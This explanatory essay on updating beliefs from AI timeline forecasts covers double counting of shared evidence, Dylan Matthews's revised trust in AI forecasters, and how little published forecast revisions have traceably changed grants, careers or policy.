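Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will automate AI research within two years. A new model then does well on a hard benchmark, and this result is twice as likely if AI will automate AI research by then as if it won't. The reader's odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability to about 18%.

Over the next week, five researchers announce that the same result has shortened their timelines. As in the earlier example of the forecaster and two colleagues, the reader should stay at 18% if they add nothing else. But real researchers usually know something that the others don't. Suppose each of the five also has independent private evidence that would multiply the odds by 1.2. The reader should count the benchmark once and the private evidence five times:

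(1 ÷ 9) × 2 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 0.55, or about 36%

A reader who treats the announcements as five independent signals will count the benchmark five times too:

(1 ÷ 9) × (2 × 1.2)⁵ ≈ 8.8, or about 90%

So the five announcements together justify a change from 18% to 36%, but all of it comes from what the researchers know separately. The error from counting shared evidence repeatedly grows quickly with the number of researchers. If n researchers share evidence that multiplies the odds by s, a reader who counts it every time will overstate the odds by a factor of sⁿ⁻¹, which here is 2⁴ = 16.

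AI forecasters often draw on the same evidence, METR's time-horizon graph. In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a writer with long timelines complains that people keep using the graph because other methods give less support to short timelines. The writer still called it one of their only reasons in the past couple of years for moving toward shorter timelines. Kokotajlo remembered feeling slightly relieved when he saw the graph, because he had expected even faster progress. The same graph moved the two in opposite directions, so a reader who knew only which way each had moved would think they had seen conflicting evidence.

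Some published numbers are also less considered than they look. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's April forecasts, Greenblatt first placed his own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After thinking more carefully, he corrected this in a reply to his own comment, saying he was close to Lifland. A reader who had counted the first comment as support for Kokotajlo would have needed to see the reply to learn of the correction.

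In November, Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. Double counting could cause that mistake, though he didn't claim it had.

### A skeptic who now trusts the forecasters

Readers can also change how much they trust a whole group. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference and was taken aback by how much of the conversation was about AI. He worried in a Vox article that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from helping poor people and animals. In 2026 he wrote on the EA Forum that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong.

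Much like Karnofsky in 2007, Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream scientists and institutions would be responding to it. He also had a bias against anything that sounded like futurism. His biggest change was to put "much, much more" trust in the people who had predicted transformative AI. He cites forecasts for 2025 by Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose main error was to underestimate AI companies' revenue. He is still extremely skeptical when someone in this group predicts that the economy will grow by 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses the idea outright.

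Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, which has funded AI safety for a decade, so his new view also suits his employer. But he names the article he got wrong and the habits of thought that led to the mistake, and he calls his new rule a blunt heuristic.

A commenter named Henry doubted that the AI safety field had made AI any safer, and admitted that he didn't want "the ego hit" of having been wrong about AI safety. AI companies might have studied how their models work anyway, because customers don't want a product nobody understands. Another commenter, who had once considered even Cotra's timelines absurdly short, now thought the AI safety community had been right about progress, but said that whether it had done much about the risk was a different debate.

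Being right about progress also doesn't prove that someone is right about how dangerous AI is. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the group has good judgment about both progress and danger, a 20% chance that it has good judgment about progress only, and a 60% chance that it has neither. A group with good judgment about progress has an 80% chance of forecasting it correctly, and one without has a 20% chance. After a correct forecast, the reader's credences should be:

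| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgment about progress | 40% | 73% |
| Good judgment about danger | 20% | 36% |

The reader should trust the group more on both progress and danger, but the forecast can't show whether the group's judgment about danger is good. If the group does understand progress, its judgment about danger is still as likely to be bad as good.

Readers can easily extend this trust too far. One commenter argued that they should now give the same trust to people who take the welfare of AI systems seriously, some of whom made none of the original forecasts. Matthews's judgment is also subject to selection bias, since he noticed the group partly because events had favored it. He mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case in which similar speculation went badly. Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's failed predictions had the opposite bias. Readers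 would learn more by choosing the groups and questions before checking the results.

### Grants, careers and policy

There are few documented cases in which a published update changed someone else's grant, career or policy. The clearest link to funding is Karnofsky's 2016 essay, which came a year before Open Philanthropy's large grants in the field. But he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which had already begun to support such work, so the essay explained the change more than it caused it.

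AI 2027 reached powerful people as a forecast, before the revisions that made the news. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. Marcus writes that many of its talking points have resonated in Washington, which he regrets. Neither source identifies a decision that AI 2027 changed. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo also testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. His testimony is evidence of access, but not of influence on policy.

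Lifland told AXRP that people were entering AI safety because of AI 2027. He thought they probably understood the danger more clearly than people who arrived by other routes. He gave no figures, and again he was describing the effect of the scenario itself, not of the later changes to its dates.

Examples are scarce partly because a forecast can change a lot without changing the best decision. Suppose a funder can pay for either a long training program that does three units of good if AGI arrives after it ends and none otherwise, or a short project that does one unit either way. The program is better as long as the chance that AGI arrives after it ends is above one third. If that chance falls from 60% to 45%, the funder should still choose the program, but if it falls further to 30%, the funder should switch to the short project.

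The AI Futures Project's own recommendations were fairly stable too. In January 2026, after lengthening its timelines, it still said AGI might come soon and people should prepare. In July it proposed slowing development so that superintelligence wouldn't arrive until 2040, and in November it called a pause or substantial slowdown incredibly urgent. The shorter forecast made the proposal more pressing, but the team had wanted a slowdown before it saw METR's report.

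Mowshowitz advises people to make plans that don't depend on a single date. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. People who follow this advice will have less reason to change course each time a forecaster revises a date. Funders could still make the influence of forecasts easier to trace by stating, when they announce a grant, which forecast it depends on and how far that forecast would have to move before they changed their minds.
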